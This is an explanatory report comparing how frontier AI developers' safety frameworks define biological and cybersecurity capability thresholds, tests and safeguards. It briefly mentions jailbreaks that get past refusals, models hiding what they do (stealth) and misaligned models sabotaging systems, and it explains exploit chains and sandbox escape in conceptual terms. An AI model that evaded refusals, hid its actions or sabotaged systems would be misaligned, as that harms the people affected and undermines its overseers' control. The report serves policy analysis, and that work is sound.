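# Capability thresholds for biological and cybersecurity risk in AI developers' safety frameworks

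## What is a safety framework, and what does a capability threshold do?

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People use these models mostly for ordinary work such as writing and programming, but the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The developers have published policies for this risk, called safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to particular safeguards once a model has them.

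A capability threshold is a written description of something a model could do alone or help a person do. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer's duties change. OpenAI has two levels. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

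### The if-then commitment

The frameworks share a conditional form. As the Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

In the primer's worked example, the "if" part, or tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the "then" part, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it.

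People who expect dangerous capabilities within a year and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment, since the sceptics give up little beyond the cost of running tests. A company also learns from the commitment what to build and roughly by when. The Carnegie Endowment primer makes an advocate's case, as its author helped develop the idea and encouraged companies to adopt it, but it acknowledges that the tests are still new. The commitment depends on those tests, because it applies only once somebody has established that a model has the capability.

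According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want common standards that would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They left open who would enforce the limits.

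### How the frameworks developed, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The company organised it around "AI safety levels", which are loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. Each higher level requires stricter measures.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company called its own estimates of these levels speculative. Google DeepMind then published a Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, a general term that is not equivalent to OpenAI's "critical" rating. The Carnegie Endowment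 observed in September 2024 that this early version left the company to choose safeguards for each level case by case, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had tied safeguards to levels in advance.

Governments then asked for more frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish them if they had not already done so. The UK government said in its press release that each framework would describe when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. In the most extreme case, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The promise was voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

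In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported that it was revising its thresholds and its strategy for reducing risk. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI explained that "low" and "medium" had played no operational part in the work. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

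OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this update was under way by 18 August 2026, two weeks before the Astra announcement. A separate document has covered legal duties in California and the European Union since May 2026, though OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

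### Which dangers get a threshold

Most harmful uses of AI never come near a threshold. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ransomware that shuts down one hospital falls far below that level, and the company deals with such harms through its other safety measures. The beta version used the same order of economic damage but referred only to harm to "many individuals", without giving a number. OpenAI warns in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, that it may define catastrophic risk differently there than in its safety framework.

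For OpenAI to track a capability closely, the risk it creates must meet five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a believable threat model ends in harm of the size just given.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for instance) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
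- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can stop it from following.

OpenAI judges that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research) meet all five criteria. It dropped persuasion in version 2 because it judged that persuasion did not fit. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research list, partly on the ground that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A grave danger can therefore lack a threshold if the developer has no good way to measure a model's contribution to it.

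### From threat model to release decision

Suppose a developer worries about a person with basic laboratory training who wants to make a known pathogen. Its staff start with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they face today. Here the obstacle might be that the person has no expert to consult when an experiment fails.

The threshold follows from the threat model. Here it would be something like "the model gives such a novice enough help to succeed", which is close to OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

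Nobody can test that directly, because the test would consist of making the weapon, so developers use substitutes. OpenAI examines whether a model can supply critical information, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong, at five stages from the initial idea to release of the agent. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the real threshold. When the results leave doubt, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

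The developer then makes a determination, a formal decision that the model has, has not or may have reached the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results and other evidence, including how good the tests were. If the group finds that a model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring of users, and security controls against theft. The group then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and makes a recommendation to company leadership, which decides whether to release the model.

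If a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, the developer starts work on safeguards before determining whether it has. The developer may also have to make several decisions before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI describes one safety review before a model passes from research to use by its own employees, and another before release outside the company.

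### Threshold, test score and remaining risk

The threshold, the test score and the remaining risk are separate but easily confused. The threshold concerns what a model would enable people to do in the world. The test score is evidence of that, often indirect. The remaining risk depends on both the model and the conditions of its use, including who has access, how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and how quickly staff notice abuse.

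In the pathogen example, a model might answer 80 per cent of a set of laboratory questions correctly (an invented figure). A novice might still be unable to finish the work with its help, because they may lack skills that written answers cannot supply. Even if the model has crossed the threshold, the danger to the public could be small as long as malicious users cannot use this capability.

OpenAI's beta blurred the distinction between the last two. The company planned to run the same tests on a model with and without its safety measures, and to release it only if the result with them was "medium" or lower. But a model that refuses every test question scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge to answer, and a user who finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model past its refusals) can still get at what the refusals hide. In version 2, OpenAI dropped the method, calling it "flawed".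 It now assesses what each safeguard does, and a model rated High keeps that rating however good its safeguards are.

Under both the old and new versions of OpenAI's framework, a model with dangerous underlying abilities could be released if its safeguards were good enough. The wording did change as Fortune (2025) reported, from ruling out the release of anything above "medium" risk to considering the release of "high risk" models, but the old limit applied to a model after safeguards and the new label applies to its ability before them.

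If version 2 is really looser than the beta, the difference is in what counts as good enough. The beta had a written description of "medium" for each category, while version 2 calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections mostly give no level of assurance, which makes the document a weak commitment. That objection seems fair, because version 2 describes what sort of evidence OpenAI will collect but not how much of it would be enough to stop a release.

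### Uplift and elicitation

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. In the ideal experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment, capable non-experts get time, money, basic equipment and the model, a control group gets the same without the model, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. If 5 in 100 people succeeded without the model and 20 in 100 with it (again invented numbers), the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The same result could be described as a fourfold increase, which gives a different impression.

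Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on the baseline. For its High biology threshold, OpenAI compares access to the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. If it had used the previous year's models instead, each new release might look like a small step, and the help available to a novice could grow a great deal without any one model crossing the threshold.

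Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test. A model that refuses, or that lacks the tools a real attacker would give it, will look weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore tests models with refusals almost entirely removed and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. Elicitation is easy to get wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's abilities.

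Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it passes by recalling similar problems from its training data. Most tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may not have reached it. Developers can respond by acting on signs that a threshold is near, but it is hard to know how early to act. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold scale-up, and the company later conceded that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

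### Model weights and marginal risk

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and copying them in effect copies the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The frameworks therefore require security controls as well as safeguards against misuse, and a developer that publishes its weights gives up much of its ability to enforce either. Under OpenAI's testing rules, if the company plans to release a model's weights, testers should also try retraining the model, as an attacker could.

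Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Uplift is measured against a different baseline, so a model could provide large uplift over the tools of 2021 but add little marginal risk if a rival already offers the same help to anyone who asks.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The provision is reasonable because strict safeguards on one model achieve less when an equivalent model is easily available without them. The danger is that each company could use another's weaker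 safeguards to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI intends the requirement to remain more protective to prevent this, but that standard is relative, so weak safeguards could meet it if the other developer had none.

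## What must a model be able to do to cross a biology threshold?

Most developers have one main biology threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with little scientific training significant help towards a biological weapon, beyond what other resources would give them. The frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI differed only slightly on this point, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

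Developers word their biology thresholds differently on whom the model helps, whether the weapon is known or new, what they compare the model with, and how much harm must be possible. As a result, the same model can cross one developer's threshold but not another's.

### OpenAI's High threshold

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model has High capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021. The company was still applying this framework in September 2026, when it announced that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity.

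OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, so a biology student would qualify and most lawyers would not. "Counterfactual" means that only uplift over the 2021 baseline counts. A model provides no counterfactual uplift by reciting a textbook, because novices already had textbooks in 2021.

The model must also enable the novice to succeed, not just inform them. OpenAI's legal framework repeats the wording of the High threshold and adds examples, in which a model can give step-by-step instructions and fix common laboratory failures and still fall below the threshold. Above the threshold, the model's help resembles a conversation with a specialist, would be hard for an outsider to find online or in manuals, and leads to successful troubleshooting. These are differences of degree, so someone at the company has to judge when the help is good enough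 to cross the threshold.

The definition also leaves open how many novices must succeed. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. If a million people had the necessary background (an invented figure), the lower reading would mean that 100 more people could make a weapon, and the higher reading a million. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same weakness across the industry. Every framework it examined used a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these words refers to an agreed amount.

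Even very good advice may not be enough to produce a weapon, since the novice still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. Amazon's 2025 threshold is met only if the model enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon "reliably", which partly accounts for these practical obstacles.

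OpenAI's definition of High capability does not specify a scale of harm. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, presumably applies. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI paraphrased the threshold as helping a novice cause "severe biological harm". However, the legal framework uses the same wording for High and covers incidents with more than 50 deaths. A model that helped novices make something that could kill a hundred people would meet the literal definition, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI would classify it as High.

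### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology in either of two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new "Class A" agent, a category the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for agents it associates with high mortality and easy transmission.

On the second route, the model uses laboratory tools and equipment to complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. The biological agent can be new or one that governments already regulate. This is a new kind of threat because an attacker would no longer need skilled people to do the work. This route does not include chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests across the whole category because biological threats can be more severe.

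Many more people are novices with a basic technical background than experts with advanced training, so OpenAI expects a High model to make attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. Experts could do more harm by developing a new agent, and OpenAI estimates that one of the severity it describes could kill millions of people, with few defences available.

Neither level covers an expert who gets help with a known weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's framework covered that case in May 2025, at a level it called "medium". Microsoft used "critical" for a model that significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon. OpenAI would call roughly the same model High, so the labels are a poor guide to how two companies' models compare.

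### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and deploy, a non-novel weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

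CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold, but it also includes deployment and a scale of harm. It has no baseline year. For CB-1's 2025 predecessor, Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise. The older threshold also covered help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon. If both definitions are read literally, a model that helped only with production could have crossed the older threshold but would not cross CB-1.

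To cross CB-2, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team that uses the model to get from designing an agent to deploying it. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists.

Footnotes make most of these terms more concrete. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The "small number" of specialists is in the hundreds. "Without the model" means, for example, that the team could use only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19's or worse.

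### How version 3.3 changed CB-2

Anthropic introduced this wording in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

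Anthropic said it changed the CB-2 threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". It had described most of its April changes, in version 3.1, as clarifications, but it called this one a revision, and the change is too large to be a clarification. The new text implies that an attacker can find money and trained scientists more easily than the rare person who knows how to design a new agent.

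The new test requires more of the model. In February, helping an expert team work twice as fast could have counted as significant help, but now it counts only if the team no longer needs the specialist. The team must also be able to complete the whole process with the model, so a serious weakness at one stage could keep the model below the threshold.

The harm test became easier to meet. A weapon now qualifies if it could cause another disaster on the scale of COVID-19, whereas before it had to be able to cause something far worse.

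Models can usually assist with a job before they can replace the person who does it, so a model will probably cross the new threshold later than it would have crossed the old one. A strict reading of the old harm requirement makes this less certain, because very few weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic might have struggled to show that any model helped with one.

The new wording gives evaluators a clearer question, since they can compare a model's work with that of a particular kind of specialist. But by Anthropic's count, only hundreds of people have that expertise, which limits who can make the comparison.

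### Google DeepMind and Meta

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) has a Critical Capability Level called "CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if, in reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google classes attackers by their resources and does not mention their training or distinguish known weapons from new ones.

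Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. In an invented example, a model that raised the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by one percentage point would add 1,000 expected deaths, as many as a model that raised the chance of an attack killing 2,000 people by 50 points. A developer that follows this definition therefore has to estimate how likely attacks are, as well as whether a novice could carry one out. Estimates of likelihood are very uncertain for events that have rarely or never happened.

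The April version added a lower step, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the addition but criticised the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement.

Under version 2 of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta published with its safety report on the Muse Spark model, the company's staff first identify catastrophic outcomes, including chemical and biological ones. They then work out threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model matters if it would "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios. The scenarios involve both states and other groups, and Meta distinguishes between attackers with high and low skill.

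Under version 1.1, Meta had considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. That test was narrower because a model could hardly meet it if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Meta's biology scenarios in May 2025 involved small groups with low or moderate skills becoming able to complete complex chemical and biological work.

### The definitions compared

The thresholds of the three developers that define them by a type of attacker differ as follows.

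| Threshold | Who gets help | Weapon | Baseline | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known | Tools of 2021 | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | New; known agents count if the model works alone | None stated | Comparable to a "Class A" agent on the expert route |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Non-novel | None stated | Serious potential for catastrophe |
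| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | No generative AI | Severe |
| Google, Tracked Capability Level | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |

The choice of baseline can change the result more than wording such as "meaningful" does. Suppose 2 in 100 novices could make a certain agent with the tools of 2021, 4 with the best models of 2023, and 15 with models anyone can use today. If 18 succeed with a new model, the uplift is 16 percentage points against the 2021 baseline, 14 against 2023 and 3 against today.

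OpenAI seems to use 2021 to represent the period before frontier AI, as it does in its "net new" criterion. Google's baseline has a similar purpose but no date. If ordinary databases and laboratory services improve, an attacker without generative AI becomes more capable, so the uplift Google attributes to its model could shrink.

The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for both fixed and moving baselines and did not choose between them. Comparing models with a fixed year keeps a general improvement in tools from hiding a dangerous rise in ability. But the risk from other sources also changes, so a comparison with an old year may eventually be a poor measure of the risk that one more model would add.

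A fixed year seems the better choice for a capability threshold, because the threshold is meant to identify when a model has become dangerous in itself. A developer can still consider rival models later, when it weighs marginal risk.

### One model under several definitions

With a hypothetical model's help, biology undergraduates can make and release a known agent that could kill several thousand people, which very few of them could have done with the tools of 2021. A rival company already offers almost the same help to anyone. The model also helps a team of scientists with several million dollars who are trying to design an agent far worse than COVID-19. It shortens their work from three years to two, but they still have to recruit a leading specialist. The model cannot run a laboratory by itself.

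Under OpenAI's framework, this model has High capability. The rival's product doesn't change that, because the framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The model is probably not Critical, since the scientists could have done the same work without it, though more slowly.

Under Anthropic's framework, the model crosses CB-1 if several thousand deaths count as catastrophic, but the definition specifies no number of deaths. The model does not cross the current CB-2, because the team still needs its specialist. It might well have crossed the February version of CB-2, because saving one year out of three is arguably significant help and the agent would be far worse than COVID-19.

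Google would have to decide whether the expected deaths amount to severe harm. If they do, the model reaches the Critical Capability Level. If the harm is only significant, it reaches the tracked level. Under Meta's earlier framework, the rival's product would have been a reason to say the model did not "uniquely enable" the attack. Under version 2, the model could still "substantially contribute" to it.

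Small changes to the example reverse some of these results. If the model did replace the specialist, but the agent were only about as harmful as COVID-19, the model would cross Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold and would not have crossed the February version. OpenAI would probably class the model as Critical under the expert route.

If instead the model could operate an automated laboratory and produce a regulated agent without human help, it would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by the second route. It would not cross CB-2, because the weapon is not new, but it could cross CB-1 if people with basic training could use the model to obtain and deploy the weapon.

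### Why nuclear and radiological risks are separate

Safety researchers often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and Google's thresholds still do, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered all four kinds, but since the February 2026 rewrite, its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds have covered only chemical and biological weapons. Meta's current framework also has a chemical and biological category.

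OpenAI has explained its reasons most fully. It cites both the secrecy that prevents outsiders from studying nuclear weapons properly and the physical barriers to building them. A group would need fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) and specialised equipment, which governments control closely. Advice from a model does not remove these barriers, whereas OpenAI treats the shortage of expert help in biology as an obstacle that a model could remove.

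This reasoning is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A radiological device needs no fissile material and much less engineering, so the barriers OpenAI lists mostly do not apply to it. OpenAI still groups the two together as a subject for further research. Its legal framework has a category for all four kinds of weapon, but the descriptions of the two upper levels refer only to biological and chemical threats.

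OpenAI has not set a score or level of ability in the nuclear and radiological category that would oblige it to act. It plans instead to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, which has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answers would help anyone build a weapon.

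## What must a model be able to do to cross a cybersecurity threshold?

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks that now require skilled people. To be rated Critical, a model must be able to work by itself to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal. Other developers set different thresholds, and Anthropic's current policy has none for cybersecurity.

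### Vulnerabilities, exploits and operations

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets people do things they should not be able to do. For example, a hospital's web server might accept file names from visitors without checking them, so that a visitor who types a certain name receives patient records. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of the flaw. Writing a working exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw, because many flaws only crash a program and give the attacker nothing.

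Once software maintainers know about a vulnerability, they can write a fix, or patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability they don't yet know about, so even a hospital that installs every update is exposed to it. Known vulnerabilities stay useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to update.

A hardened target is a system that its operators have made difficult to attack. They might update it promptly, limit what each account can do, and run risky programs in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the machine. To break into such a system, an attacker often needs a series of exploits, called an exploit chain. For example, one exploit might take over a web browser, another might escape the browser's sandbox, and a third might gain an administrator's rights.

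An exploit chain is only part of an attack. In an end-to-end operation, the attacker chooses a target, gets in, moves through the network to the machines they want to reach, and steals data or shuts something down, usually while trying to stay unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to describe possible attacks stage by stage and look for the bottlenecks where a model could give attackers uplift.

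### OpenAI's High threshold

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two examples of how a model could do this. It could automate whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened targets", or it could automate work on "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which covers both their discovery and their use in attacks.

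A hypothetical criminal group's bottleneck might be that only four of its members know how to move through a company's network. If each break-in takes one of them two weeks, the group manages about 100 a year. A model that writes more convincing scam emails changes little, because the group already gets into more networks than it has time to rob. A model that can move through networks itself could let the group rob thousands of companies, though no single robbery would be worse than before. At this level, OpenAI is mainly concerned that automation could multiply attacks of existing kinds and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

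A model can cross the threshold through its skill with vulnerabilities alone, even if it cannot plan or complete an attack, because human attackers could do the rest. OpenAI does not say here that the vulnerabilities must be zero-days, so "discovery" could mean finding a flaw that nobody knew about or finding which of a company's servers still have a known one. The first reading is more plausible because attackers have long had automatic scanners that do the second.

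"Reasonably hardened" is harder to define. OpenAI doesn't list the defences a target must have, so the phrase could describe a company that installs updates and uses two-step logins, or one that also has staff watching its network day and night. The standard also changes over time, since precautions that seem reasonable one year may look careless a few years later. OpenAI's cyber threshold has no fixed baseline, unlike its biology threshold, which uses the tools of 2021. Without one, "existing bottlenecks" is unclear too. If last year's models had already removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that a new model with the same ability removes nothing.

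"Operationally relevant" presumably excludes flaws that no attacker would bother with, such as those in programs that hardly anybody runs. But a minor flaw can become valuable when an attacker combines it with others, so evaluators can't always judge its relevance in isolation.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and objects to the word "automating", because models might become dangerous by helping human hackers enormously before they can automate the work. The objection is fair to the threshold's two examples, but OpenAI introduces them with "including by", so a model could in principle meet the threshold by removing a bottleneck in some other way.

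OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can either develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This description is broader than the framework's in that it includes assistance as well as automation, so it would cover the critic's concern about a model that helps hackers. But it is stricter about vulnerabilities, because it requires zero-days and well-defended systems. A model could therefore count as High under one description but not the other.

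### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The two routes to Critical roughly correspond to the two routes to High, with harder targets and less human help.

| Level and route | What the model does | Target | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, operations | Automates whole operations | "Reasonably hardened" | Not stated |
| High, vulnerabilities | Automates finding and exploiting flaws | Systems with "operationally relevant" flaws | Not stated |
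| Critical, zero-days | Finds unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and builds working exploits | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | Nothing, though the model may use tools |
| Critical, new strategies | Devises and carries out a new kind of attack from start to finish | "Hardened targets" | Set a general goal |

At this level, OpenAI worries that a single attacker could break into almost any system, including military and industrial systems and OpenAI's own. It considers new kinds of cyber operation the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and rare. Defenders have had no chance to prepare for a method they have never seen.

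Much of the difference between High and Critical is the number of hardened systems a model can break. A model that could break one with a zero-day would be High under the paraphrase in *Strengthening cyber resilience*. To be Critical, it must do so across "many" systems, but OpenAI gives no number and does not define "system". If a system is a software product, exploits for one browser and one operating system cover two systems, but if it is each computer that runs the product, a flaw in one popular browser could affect millions.

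In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, citing working exploit chains against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, along with other tests. It summarised the finding as an ability to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is looser than the threshold's "without human intervention", since a person might still guide some steps. The summary also omits the requirements that the systems be critical and the exploits cover all severity levels.

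The route through new strategies depends heavily on what "novel" means. Read strictly, it might require a method of attack that security specialists have never seen. But when OpenAI explains the risk, its examples of novel operations include those that use novel zero-days. On that reading, an otherwise familiar intrusion into a company's network would count if the model found one new flaw along the way, which would make the route much easier. "High level desired goal" is also open to interpretation. "Disrupt this company" is clearly a general goal, but if the instruction also names the software to attack, the person giving it has already done some of the planning.

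The critique described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high", but Astra reached it less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the definition. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In November a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, received the Critical rating, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

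### Google DeepMind and Meta

Version 3.1 of Google's framework lists cyber, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation as its three kinds of misuse, meaning harm that people could do with the model. A separate part of the framework covers AI research and the model's own conduct, and includes a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its circumstances). OpenAI's cyber threshold covers both misuse and the model's own conduct.

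Meta measures whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario by how much uplift it gives someone trying to carry the scenario out. This test does not depend on automation. A model that told a skilled team where to look at each stage of an intrusion could contribute substantially to a cyberattack even if people typed every command. The same model might not meet OpenAI's High threshold if "automating" is read strictly.

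Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" matters more for cyberattacks than for most dangers. Attackers can already buy exploits, hire specialists and download hacking tools, so a model would seldom be the only way to carry out an attack. The newer test can cover a model that makes an attack much cheaper or faster, even if the attack is possible without it.

### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

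The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not cover cyberattacks, and Anthropic does not explain why in the policy. Two of the table's four rows cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research.

Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of attacks that cost $300 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it might not destabilise global systems. Anthropic could reasonably think that most cyberattacks fall below its level, though this is an inference from its definition. Some attacks on electricity or finance plainly could reach that level.

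Anthropic leaves concerns outside the policy's focus to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on AI's effects on society. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover at least the dangers in the table, so Anthropic can add cyberattacks without a threshold for them. Anthropic must explain how it chose which dangers to assess.

Two of the existing rows cover cyber skill indirectly. The row on misaligned systems applies to a model that has wide access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe later. The other row applies to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by hacking. However, a model could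 become an excellent hacker before it reaches that point.

A model with Astra's cyber skills might therefore not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could still restrict it, and writes that it would strongly consider a pause for safety even where the policy doesn't require one. But it has not said what level of cyber skill would lead it to do either, and the main purpose of a threshold is to set that level in advance.

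### The case for and against a cyber threshold

Defenders need the same skills as attackers. A hospital's security staff search its server for flaws, and they may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Their request to a model could be identical to an attacker's. Biology has dual-use research too, but far fewer people need help making a dangerous pathogen than testing software. If a developer refuses all such requests once a model crosses a threshold, defenders lose a useful tool, while attackers may use another model.

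OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. This is a reason not to withhold capable models from defenders. It is also a reason to have a threshold, because defenders gain a head start only if they get a new capability before everyone else, and developers need a way to decide which models warrant early access for defenders.

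Giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day could still be unfair to defenders. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while maintainers have to write and test a patch, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. NDTV reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. OpenAI counted 588 of these vulnerabilities as previously unknown. Defenders could use such a list to plan repairs, but an attacker who got it first could exploit the vulnerabilities until the repairs were finished.

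Another difficulty is that harm from hacking comes in degrees. The same skill can expose one person's emails or cut off a region's electricity, and small crimes can add up. Two million thefts of $100,000 each would cost $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm, although no single theft would come close. OpenAI's High threshold sensibly depends on whether a model lets attackers work at a larger scale, since a threshold based only on single disastrous attacks would miss these thefts.

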